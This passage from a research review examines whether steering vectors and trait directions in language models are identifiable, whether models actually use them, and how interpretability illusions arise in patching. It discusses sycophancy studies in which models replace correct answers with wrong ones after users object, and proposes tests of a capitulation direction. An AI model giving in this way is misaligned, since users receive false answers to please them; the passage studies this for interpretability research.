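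Random additions are also a weak test of whether a trait has its own direction. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so adding one would hardly affect the formality score even if only one direction controlled formality. The additions may also have been small compared with the steering vectors, whose length the paper doesn't give. An addition had a length of 1, which would turn a steering vector of length 10 by less than six degrees.

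The principal components are harder to explain. The two sentiment vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they were 123 degrees apart. If they were equally long and had equal effects, the part of the principal component perpendicular to the mean-difference vector would have to cancel the effect of the part pointing the opposite way and still produce the full effect. To do so, it would need to be 1.8 times as effective per unit of length as the mean-difference vector. This is possible, but the proof shows only that equivalent vectors exist, so it gives no reason to expect another extraction method to find one. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the classifier's scores much. The reported effect sizes can't rule this out, because they compare steered replies with other steered replies.

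In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) made the necessary comparison with unsteered models. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. Two of their methods calculated the steering vector by subtracting average activations, and two searched for a vector that made chosen sentences more likely. In Gemma 3 12B, all four methods increased mentions of the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In Gemma 3 4B, the results were also similar across methods, but only because no method had much effect.

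The vectors found by searching were almost exactly perpendicular to the differences of averages. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction. However, this comparison comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on which a difference of averages increased mentions by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. The study is good evidence that vectors found by different methods can steer equally well, but the clear effects and the perpendicular vectors come from different settings. Even in a single setting, perpendicular vectors could work through a shared component, just as (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a component along (1, 1).

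### Whether the null space is real

If the added vectors lay in the null space, they would leave the logits unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested this, using vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and equal to it in length. The distances below measure how far the logits moved.

| Model and trait | Steering alone | Further movement from the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.73 | 40.93 |
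| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 |
| Llama, formality | 119.12 | 64.36 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.88 | 98.70 |

In Qwen, the added vectors moved the logits about as much as steering did, and in Llama 54% to 84% as much. Vectors in a null space would have left the logits unchanged, so these vectors do not appear to lie in one.

The paper emphasises a different comparison. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector moved the logits about 0.71 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But geometry alone would produce this ratio. Adding a perpendicular vector of length $L$ changes the intervention by $L$, whereas replacing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length changes it by about $\sqrt{2}L$. If the network responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

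Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the steering vector to a steady wind and the added vector to turbulence, because the added vector moves the logits in many directions without consistently changing the trait. This may well be right, but it would mean that the two vectors produce the same trait score from different outputs, which is a weaker claim than the one they proved. A finer measure of behaviour could then distinguish the vectors.

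They also estimate that the null space takes up about 94% of Llama's dimensions and 86% of Qwen's, but they based these figures on how much activations varied across 200 prompts, not on $J$. Pushing an activation along a direction in which it rarely varies can still have a large effect. In the two-dimensional example, if natural activations varied only along the first axis, this method would assign the second axis to the null space, although the output responds equally to both. The number of prompts was also too small. If each prompt supplied one activation, 200 prompts could reveal variation in at most 199 dimensions, so the method would have classed at least 95% of Llama's dimensions as null whatever the network was like. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't verify whether their estimate matches the null space of $J$.

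The published fractions don't follow from the published ranks. A rank of 57 out of 4,096 leaves 98.6% of the dimensions, not the published 94%, and Qwen's 139 out of 2,048 leaves 93%, not the published 86%. All six published fractions would be correct for a network with 1,000 dimensions. Correcting the arithmetic makes the supposed null space larger, but it still describes variation in activations rather than influence on the output.

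Other studies examined the Jacobian of a different model, Gemma 2 2B. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, estimate indirectly that the output depends on about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions at layer 12, or 86%. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130, the upper end of which is more than twice the number of dimensions. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts and found that a few directions carry most of the influence. They call the weakest third of the directions "quiet" but warn that these may not be an exact null space and may matter in some contexts. Averaging can make a direction look quieter than it is, because effects with opposite signs on different prompts cancel out.

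Directions with very little direct effect on the logits can also have a use. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write almost entirely to such directions. These neurons increase the overall size of the activation, which can change how confident the model is because the model rescales the activation before it computes the logits.

A more direct test of two candidate vectors would compare $Jv$ for each. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses a related technique, the Jacobian lens. It applies an averaged Jacobian to find the words that a direction makes the model more or less disposed to produce. If two trait vectors promoted different words, they would not be equivalent, even if a judge gave the steered replies equal scores.

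The theorem is therefore sound, but it applies only where prompts share an exact null space. In that case, small amounts of steering can't distinguish $v$ from $v + v_0$. The experiments don't establish that language models have such a null space, or that it fills most of their dimensions. They do suggest that a coarse trait score often can't distinguish a steering vector from the same vector with an irrelevant component added, so a rise in a judge's ratings is not enough to confirm one precise direction.

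### Evidence from natural activations

Researchers usually compute a trait direction from the activations of actual replies, rather than trying vectors until one works. Those activations can be used to distinguish vectors that steer the model in similar ways. Different methods of calculation often give similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares differences of means with logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups. The average cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors was 0.94 to 0.99 for compassion in two models and honesty in Llama, but 0.80 for honesty in Qwen.

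*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is more successful when the activation differences for individual pairs of examples point in similar directions. This relation would be surprising if the choice of direction were arbitrary. But agreement between two calculations on the same examples doesn't rule out confounds such as length.

Natural activations also leave some ambiguity about the direction. If every activation in the example had a second entry of zero, projections onto (1, 1) and (2, 0) would always be proportional, so more such data wouldn't help to choose between them. Using both steering and reading narrows the choice further than using either alone, because steering can't determine the components that the network ignores and reading can't determine those that never vary in the data.

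*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why combining a steering vector with a reading direction requires some care. A steering vector is a displacement, whereas a reading direction is a set of weights for computing a score. Both are lists of $d$ numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. Suppose an otherwise identical network stores the second entry of each activation vector at twice the size, and its later layers halve it again. Its outputs are the same as the original network's, but the displacement (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), while the weights (1, 1) become (1, 0.5).

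Rescaling also changes which vector is the shortest one that produces a given effect, so choosing the shortest vector does not single out one direction. In the original network, the shortest vector that raises the output by 2 is (1, 1). In the rescaled network it is (1.6, 0.8), which corresponds to (1.6, 0.4) in the original coordinates. These directions differ even though the two networks behave identically. "Shortest" has a definite meaning only after someone has chosen an inner product, which defines lengths and angles.

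### Assumptions that could restore uniqueness

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training doesn't fix the inner product, because a change of coordinates can change the angles between directions while leaving every output probability the same. They propose choosing the inner product by meaning, so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical or natural gender, are perpendicular. They prove that, given enough such concepts, this inner product turns a concept's reading direction into its steering direction.

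The requirement leaves one free number in the inner product for each dimension, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers. Also, their theory applies to the last layer, where the model compares the activation with a vector for each word, but most trait directions come from earlier layers. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular pattern Park and colleagues found appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand whether traits such as sycophancy and warmth can vary independently.

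The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under specific conditions, a given linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. Under those conditions, complete information about behaviour could determine whether a concept has a linear representation, but not the coordinates.

Another way to single out directions relies on sparsity. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts that differ in several concepts but not in all of them. They assume that the difference between a pair's activations is a sum of vectors, one for each concept that changed, and look for vectors that explain the differences with as few changes per pair as possible. They prove that this recovers the concept vectors, apart from their order and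 scale, if the vectors are linearly independent and the concepts vary in sufficiently diverse combinations, which requires that no two concepts always change together.

On simple data from Gemma 2 2B, the dimensions the method recovered for two correlated concepts matched the true labels with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a standard sparse autoencoder. The advantage was smaller on sycophancy data (0.71 against 0.63) and almost disappeared for refusal (0.62 against 0.61). The method's assumptions probably fit real conversations less well. For example, the proof doesn't apply if the sycophantic texts in a dataset are always the warm ones.

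*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, another version of Venkatesh and Kurapath's paper, lists sparsity, statistical independence, several environments and consistency across layers among the assumptions that would restore uniqueness. The longer version doesn't test these remedies. Several environments would help only if they changed what the network responds to, as the second prompt did in the example. Adding more prompts that use the same dimensions would leave the same ambiguity.

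Strict identity is the hardest of the four senses of "same construct" to defend on this evidence, because steering alone can't establish that a trait is one particular direction. A weaker claim about mechanism still holds. If steering with a vector changes behaviour, some part of the vector affects the network, although other parts may do nothing. Correlation is unaffected, since researchers can measure it for whichever direction they choose. Projection and behaviour may also still be two measures of one attribute, but support for that has to come from readings of natural activations, where (1, 1) and (2, 0) give different results.

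## Whether the model uses the direction that reads or steers a trait

Even if researchers settle on one direction for a trait, they still have to find out what role it plays in the model. A trait direction can have three properties:

- It *reads* the trait if replies that show the trait project further along it than replies that don't.
- It *steers* the trait if adding it to the activations makes replies show the trait more strongly.
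- It *carries* the trait if the model's behaviour depends on it in ordinary operation, when nobody is steering.

If projection onto a direction and behaviour measure one attribute, the projection must predict the trait seen in behaviour, but the direction is part of the mechanism only if the model uses it to produce that behaviour. Most studies test whether the projection predicts the trait and whether steering along the direction changes it. A direction can pass both tests even if the model doesn't use it when it isn't being steered.

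### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a small network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so the output always equals the input.

| Hidden value | Reads the input | Steers the output | Carries the input to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
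| First ($x$) | Yes | No | No |
| Second (0) | No | Yes | No |
| Third ($x$) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second value is dormant. It is zero for every input, but adding 1 to it would raise the output by 2.

Researchers often use patching to find which part of a network carries some information. They replace part of the activation in one run with the same part from another run. Suppose inputs of 1 and 5 produce the activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) lies halfway between the first two axes. Replacing the projection of (1, 0, 1) onto this direction with that of (5, 0, 5) gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

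In ordinary operation, the input reaches the output only through the third value, which the combined direction doesn't include. Patching along that direction still changes the output, because the first value differs between the runs and the patch turns that difference into activity in the dormant second value. The patch therefore seems to show that the direction carries the input, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion.

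Removing the direction gives the same false impression. It turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Setting the third value to zero has the same effect on the output. The direction therefore reads the input, steers the output and appears to carry the input as well. Testing its parts separately shows the problem, because setting either the first or the second value to zero leaves the output at 1.

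Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave something to" with "Mary". Earlier research had shown that it relies on the order of the names and that one MLP layer contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction inside that layer so that patching along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders would make the model favour the wrong name.

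Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer, which includes the direction, slightly increased it. The layer ends by compressing 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. They could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which erased everything the layer had learned.

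A direction in the residual stream did much better, keeping most of its effect after the researchers removed the part that the relevant attention heads couldn't read. It moved the model's preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole residual stream at that token. They therefore recommend working in the residual stream, where most trait directions come from. They also found that every part of the residual stream at that layer is read by at least one later component, so at least in this model, that layer lacks the exact null space that Venkatesh and Kurapath's theorem requires.

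Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showing that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their small network the distinction between the suspicious direction and the genuine one depends on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation would give the first the role of the second. Their argument for an illusion in GPT-2 relies on treating attention heads and MLP layers as natural units.

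*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dormant pathways aren't the only danger. It describes directions that join two unrelated parts of a model, both active in ordinary operation. Suppose one part registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A patch along a direction that joins them could make the model write "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman", a rule that no competent model follows. The paper reports such directions in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A direction that joined detecting an upset user to producing praise could similarly look like sycophancy towards upset users in a model that never connects the two.

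If patching part of an activation has a larger effect than patching all of it, the effect may be an illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest push the output in the opposite direction. They found that training a direction to have the largest possible effect often produces such an excess, and that training it to match the network's own effect removes most of it. But this check can miss an illusion. In the three-value network, patching the whole activation also gives 5, so the part's effect does not exceed the whole's.

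Most trait directions are less prone to this problem because researchers compute them as differences of means instead of training them for their effect. In the three-value network, the difference between the mean activations for high and low inputs has no component along the dormant axis. However, steering far beyond the natural range magnifies every component of a direction, including ones that barely vary in ordinary use, so it can work through a pathway that the model hardly uses.

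### Reading and steering come apart in personality research

Frising and Balcells, in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, tested reading and steering for the Big Five traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain every answer. As the mob boss Tony Soprano, for example, the model disagreed with "I feel little concern for others". They used the answers to score each character on the five traits and turned the explanations into a description of the character.

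The researchers then gave the model each description together with ten general questions, such as what the primary colours are, and recorded its activations. For each trait, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the characters' scores. These directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of a trait, especially in the middle and later layers.

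This is good evidence that the directions read something about traits, but the trait scores were the model's own answers to a questionnaire, given in character. The directions therefore predict how the model would fill in a questionnaire for a given character, and testing with adjectives draws on much the same knowledge of trait words. The characters came from an online personality quiz that has its own ratings of them, and comparing the projections with those ratings would have been a more independent test.

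To test steering, the researchers asked the model to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten. Five were extraverted, such as "I am the life of the party", and five were introverted. Steering moved the choices from one kind to the other. But the directions that had separated the adjectives, which were computed from the last token of the prompt, did not steer reliably. Directions computed from an average over the whole prompt steered most reliably.

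When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength. If the description had worked through this direction, steering towards introversion should have weakened its influence. The description may have worked through something other than this direction, but the steering may also have been too limited to counteract it. The researchers added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, so the model could still draw on the description through attention when it generated its answer.

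Steering also had little visible effect on open-ended replies, such as an account of a difficult decision. Frising and Balcells judged this by reading the replies, so they could have missed a subtle change. They didn't remove the directions, so it remains unclear whether the model uses any of them when it plays a character.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, looked for a link between reading and steering across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, sycophancy, talking like a pirate and impersonating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they compared the separation between its positive and negative examples with the average trait score of the steered replies. The correlation across behaviours was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero.

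A direction that separates examples widely therefore doesn't necessarily steer well, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The paper defines separation in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores, and only the first is about what a direction reads. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a modest relation is possible. The outcome was the level of the trait under steering, not the change that steering caused, and some behaviours may have scored highly without steering.

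Steering also made the replies less coherent. They averaged 49.3 on a 100-point coherence scale, compared with about 88 for replies obtained by prompting. A judge may give an incoherent reply a high trait score because the reply exaggerates the trait, but such a reply is poor evidence about how the model normally produces the behaviour.

### Three measures on the same trials

Sun and Zhang compare the measures more directly because they could score each game in three ways: by a judge's rating, by the projection of the model's activations and by the amount of money the model gave away. In the Dictator Game, the model divides $100 with a stranger. Steering towards altruism at three times the vector's length raised its average gift from $15 to $55. The direction therefore affects a choice that is scored by a fixed rule, which is stronger evidence than a change in tone.

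The size of the effect depended on the measure. In a game where the model has cost another player $100 and can offer compensation, the strongest steering toward altruism tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by half. Steering away from altruism was less predictable, and at more than twice the vector's length it increased offers in two of the games.

The projections had a similar limitation. Prompts that encouraged generosity raised them, but prompts that encouraged selfishness left them about the same as with no such prompt. The model may be selfish by default. Or, as Sun and Zhang suggest, altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction, in which case a low projection would be a poor measure of how selfish a reply is.

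These comparisons use averages across prompts and games. A prompt that encourages generosity could raise the projection and the gift through separate mechanisms, and the averages would still rise together. A better test of whether the direction reads altruism would check whether, across replies to the same prompt in the same game, the model gives more when the projection is higher. To test whether the model uses the direction when it acts altruistically, researchers would need to remove the direction under a prompt that encourages generosity and see whether the gifts shrink.

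### A direction for good and bad outcomes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, ran the most complete test of reading, steering and carrying on a single direction, the one for valence, or how good or bad an outcome is for the model. Valence is a state that can change from one moment to the next, not a persona trait, so the results can't show whether trait directions behave the same way. But the method could be applied to traits.

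Han, Chalmers and Izmailov proposed that training models on mazes draws on a "functional welfare axis", a set of directions related to reward. Li and colleagues later studied what such a direction represents. In their task, a model makes 15 moves through a maze described in text. One kind of tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. At some point, an unavoidable wind carries the model onto one of these tiles.

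The researchers kept the outcome the same but varied whether the model received a warning and how it learned its score change. In half of the runs, the model received a warning three steps before the wind that named the tile. After the wind, the model received its score change as either a signed number or a sentence such as "The wind event added fifteen points to your score".

The researchers tested whether the direction reads the valence of the outcome. If it does, neither the wording of the report nor the earlier warning should matter once the model has identified the result. When asked whether the score had gone up or down, every model answered correctly with both wordings.

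They computed the direction as the difference between mean activations after good and bad outcomes, using 100 mazes, and tested it on 200 others. Their measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good outcome projects further along the direction than a randomly chosen bad one. A useless direction scores 0.5. To compare conditions, they calculated how much of the advantage over chance remained:

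$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{\text{AUROC in the new condition} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC in the original condition} - 0.5}$$

| Model | AUROC, number to sentence | Signal retained | AUROC, warning to no warning | Signal retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.670 to 0.648 | 0.87 | 0.830 to 0.580 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.692 to 0.667 | 0.87 | 0.827 to 0.598 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.579 to 0.626 | 1.61 | 0.751 to 0.584 | 0.34 |
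| GPT-oss-20B | 0.942 to 0.930 | 0.97 | 0.886 to 0.711 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.693 to 0.687 | 0.97 | 0.890 to 0.654 | 0.40 |

Directions computed from numerical reports kept at least 0.87 of their signal on reports in words. Directions computed from runs with a warning kept only 0.24 to 0.55 on runs without one, even though both included the same numerical report. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the direction has convergent validity across wordings but fails a test of discriminant validity, because it also responds to how the model learned of the outcome.

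Both results need some qualification. Directions computed from the verbal reports and tested on the numerical ones kept between 0.37 and 0.88, so agreement across wordings was good only when the directions were computed from the numerical reports and tested on the verbal ones.

The loss across histories also has two sources. Good and bad outcomes are harder to distinguish without a warning, whichever direction researchers use. In three of the four models, the direction computed from runs with a warning also transfers only partly to runs without one. In Qwen3-4B, a direction computed from runs without a warning reached an AUROC of only 0.670 on such runs, which is 0.170 above chance. The direction from runs with a warning reached 0.580, which is 0.080 above chance, or 47% as much. The same calculation gives 51% for Qwen3-8B, 48% for GPT-oss and slightly over 100% for Gemma. History affects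 the reading in Gemma too, but it seems to weaken the signal without changing its direction.

Li and colleagues also edited transcripts of runs that included a warning. Swapping good warnings for bad ones, and bad for good, eliminated the average difference between good and bad outcomes one turn after the wind and slightly reversed it. Swapping the later sentence, which reported where the wind had carried the model, removed only 18% of the difference. In this version of the task, the later sentence gave only a map coordinate and only the warning named the tile, so the warning's greater influence isn't surprising.

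### Steering without natural dependence

The researchers then tested whether the direction affects the model's moves. They measured how far a bad warning shifted Qwen3-4B's projection onto the direction, and added the same shift in runs without a warning. This shift meets the requirement from Craver and colleagues that an intervention stay within the natural range. It changed 3.8% of the moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions of the same size. The direction therefore steers the model, though weakly compared with an actual bad warning, which changed about 41% of moves.

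Removing the direction, by contrast, left the model able to distinguish good warnings from bad ones almost as well as before. It chose different moves after good warnings than after bad ones 31.3% of the time with nothing removed, 30.3% with the direction removed at one layer, and 31.4% with a random direction removed. The removal did affect the model, changing 8.2% of individual moves. Removing similar directions at three layers reduced the difference between its responses to good and bad warnings by about 2%, which could easily be chance.

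The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B further on mazes without the experimental warnings, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. When they repeated the tests, the results had changed.

| Measure for Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Signal retained across histories | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Direction's share in predicting the points still to come | 3% | 38% |
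| Moves changed by adding the direction | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Effect of warnings lost after removal at three layers | 2% | 19% |

After training, the model depended more on the direction, but adding the direction changed fewer of its moves. A researcher who had only steered the model would have concluded that the direction had become less important. Li and colleagues note that the trained model's moves had become more predictable, which made them harder for any intervention to change.

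The increase from 2% to 19% is somewhat uncertain. Removing the direction reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad warnings by 0.004 before training and by 0.022 afterwards, but the confidence intervals overlap. The increase also comes from a single training run. A second run with different settings raised the direction's share in predicting future points to only 9%.

The results suggest that this direction doesn't measure how good an outcome is regardless of its history, though it could still measure some other kind of valence. On several theories of emotion, an expected reward and a surprising one differ in value to the person who receives them, so a measure that depends on history might be correct. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers specify an interpretation of the direction before intervening, including which changes should affect the measurement,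 which should not, and how much the model's behaviour should depend on the direction.

### What removal can miss

A model may use a direction even if removing it changes nothing, because another direction may then serve the same function. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds that the model can recover the information from other tokens. Li and colleagues removed the direction only at the token where the model chose its move, while the warning stayed in the earlier text.

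Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that later parts of a network can partly compensate when researchers disable an attention head, which can make the head look less important than it is. They also cite experiments on zebra finches that show the opposite problem. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, which makes the region look more essential than it is.

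Removing a direction from every layer blocks more of these routes and can have a large effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this in an 80-layer model with a direction for what it calls "derailed" replies. Derailments fell from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 replies and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most replies but had no detectable effect on derailment. The comparison matters because removing a direction could also suppress the behaviour by damaging the model in general.

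### Testing a sycophancy direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, have run part of such a test for sycophancy. They asked eight models factual questions, then objected to the answers with plain doubt, an appeal to authority, distress, or other people's opinions, using five wordings of each. They studied flips, in which a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

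The researchers took questions on which a model changed its answer after some objections but not others, and compared its activations just before the second answer in the two cases. They averaged the differences to get a direction for giving in. They had decided beforehand that a usable direction must reach an AUROC of 0.70 on held-out questions. Only the three largest models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, met this threshold. The researchers then removed the direction at every layer in two of these models and, for comparison, in a smaller model that had missed the threshold.

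| Model | AUROC | Flips without removal | Change after removal, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen 7B, the direction carries some of the tendency to give in, but about three quarters of the flips remained after it was removed. In Llama, the direction reads flips moderately well, but removing it had no measurable effect. However, 13% of the replies in that experiment got stuck repeating themselves. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a model is likely to depend on a direction only if the direction reads the trait well. This is plausible, but they tested only three models, and the interval for the smallest one includes an effect as large as Qwen 7B's. They also didn't report removing a random direction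 from Qwen 7B.

The direction may partly read the type of objection. Each question came with only one objection of each type, so every comparison between a flip and a firm answer also compared two types of objection. The researchers computed separate directions for each type and found some agreement among them, so objection type is unlikely to explain the whole result. A design that specified the expected invariances first could have avoided the problem by using several objections of the same type for each question.

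A fuller test could adapt Li and colleagues' method. Suppose researchers propose that a direction reads how strongly a model is inclined to side with a user against its own answer. They could write down the following predictions before collecting any data.

| Change to the conversation | Predicted reading | What the direction may read if the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the user's objection | Unchanged | Particular words |
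| Swap which of two wrong answers the user favours | Unchanged | A particular answer |
| Let the user state the same view before the model answers instead of afterwards | Unchanged | The order of the conversation |
| Have the user correct a real mistake | Lower, even if the model agrees | Agreement or changes of mind in general |
| Have the user express distress but no opinion | Lower | Emotional tone |
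| Instruct the model to please the user | Higher | Something unrelated to sycophancy |

The researchers should compute the direction under one set of conditions and test it under the others, using new questions. They should also do the reverse, because transfer in Li and colleagues' experiment sometimes worked only one way. They should report both how much signal the direction retains in the new condition and how well a direction computed in that condition performs there. Otherwise they can't tell whether the signal is weaker or different.

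To test steering, researchers could measure how much further a firm objection moves the projection than a neutral "Are you sure?" does. If the difference is 3 units, they should add 3 units, not 30, in conversations with the neutral question and count how many more correct answers the model gives up. Aamir and Bin Adil didn't try adding their direction, but they note that if removing it reduces flips, adding it should increase them.

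To test whether the model naturally depends on the direction, the researchers would remove it at every layer and at every token from a firm objection onwards, and compare the result with removing random directions. If the model still gives up its answers, they should train a new classifier on the remaining activations. If that classifier can still predict which answers the model will give up, the information survived the removal, and the result doesn't show that the model can do without it.

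The test should cover several kinds of behaviour too. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions for the same kind of output were much more similar than directions for different kinds, with an average absolute cosine 0.41 higher. A direction computed from factual flips therefore needs separate tests on opinion questions and requests for personal advice. If removing the direction reduces only factual flips, "capitulation" would be a better name for it than "sycophancy".

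Because sycophancy is a lasting tendency, the researchers would also have to measure it across many conversations. A model's average projection onto the sycophancy direction over those conversations should predict how often it sides with users in new ones. They should repeat the test under different personas, since trait directions can change with the character a model is playing.

Some of the predictions are open to dispute. For example, one researcher might argue that a model that gives in only after repeated objections is less sycophantic than one that gives in at once, while another might count the repeated objections as new evidence. They would then expect different readings from the same conversation. If they write down their expectations before the experiment, the result can count against one of them, and nobody can redefine sycophancy afterwards to match the direction's readings.

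## Whether representing a trait is the same as having it

A model can use a direction without showing the trait in the direction's label. To write a cruel character, or to recognise a cruel message and refuse to help with it, a model has to represent cruelty somehow, but it doesn't have to be cruel. A direction labelled "cruelty" could therefore stand for any of three things:

- *the concept*, which is active whenever cruelty is relevant to the text, whoever is being cruel
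- *a speaker*, meaning how cruel the author of the current words seems to be, whether that is a user or a character
- *the model's own tendency* to be cruel in its replies

The usual method for finding trait directions can't distinguish the concept of a trait, a speaker who has the trait, and the model's own behaviour, because all three tend to be present in replies that show the trait. Researchers need cases in which the three don't all occur together, such as the following.

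| When the researcher takes the reading | Concept | Speaker | Own tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind model summarises a report on torture | High | Low | Low |
| A user who made threats earlier asks about the weather | Low | High | Low |
| A model trained to be cruel reads its first question, about a spreadsheet | Low | Low | High |

In the spreadsheet case, the text contains no sign of cruelty, so a high reading would have to come from the model's training. That reading should also predict cruelty in later conversations.

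A model's representation of a speaker's trait is harder to distinguish from the model's own tendency when the model itself is speaking. A model may produce its replies by representing the Assistant as a certain kind of speaker and writing what that speaker would write. That representation would then partly cause the model's behaviour.

### When an activation counts as a representation

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature:

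- *Information*: the state carries information about the feature.
- *Exploitability*: the system can make its behaviour depend on that information.
- *Behaviour*: using the information enables behaviour related to the feature that survives small changes in conditions.
- *Role*: the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. If $R$ is the state and $z$ the feature, then

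$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the feature and $H(z \mid R)$ is what remains once the state is known. Suppose half of all messages are cruel, which gives an uncertainty of 1 bit. A reading that classifies 90% of both kinds correctly leaves 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information.

Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. The map represents only the streets, because drivers use only the information about the streets to navigate.

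A model that detects cruelty and refuses to take part could meet all four conditions. Yetman limits the account to states that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs, and sets aside states that the world is supposed to fit, such as desires. A state that detects cruelty is like a belief, while an inclination to be cruel is closer to a desire. Meeting the conditions is therefore evidence that a direction represents cruelty, but not that the model is cruel.

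Asking what would count as an error may help distinguish representing a trait from having it. A model that reads a user as cruel is wrong if the user was only quoting a film, whereas an inclination to be cruel can be bad or weak but can't be wrong about anything.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a representation exists either. In another of Yetman's examples, Maha leaves her usual route home to collect her children from school. She may have a map in her head, or she may take every right turn until she gets there. A model could likewise write a convincing villain from stock phrases, though this becomes less likely as the plots become less familiar.

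### Whose emotion a direction tracks

The best-known study of this problem concerns emotions, which are shorter-lived than traits. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026), from Anthropic, computed directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes the method. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then removed the main components of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues.

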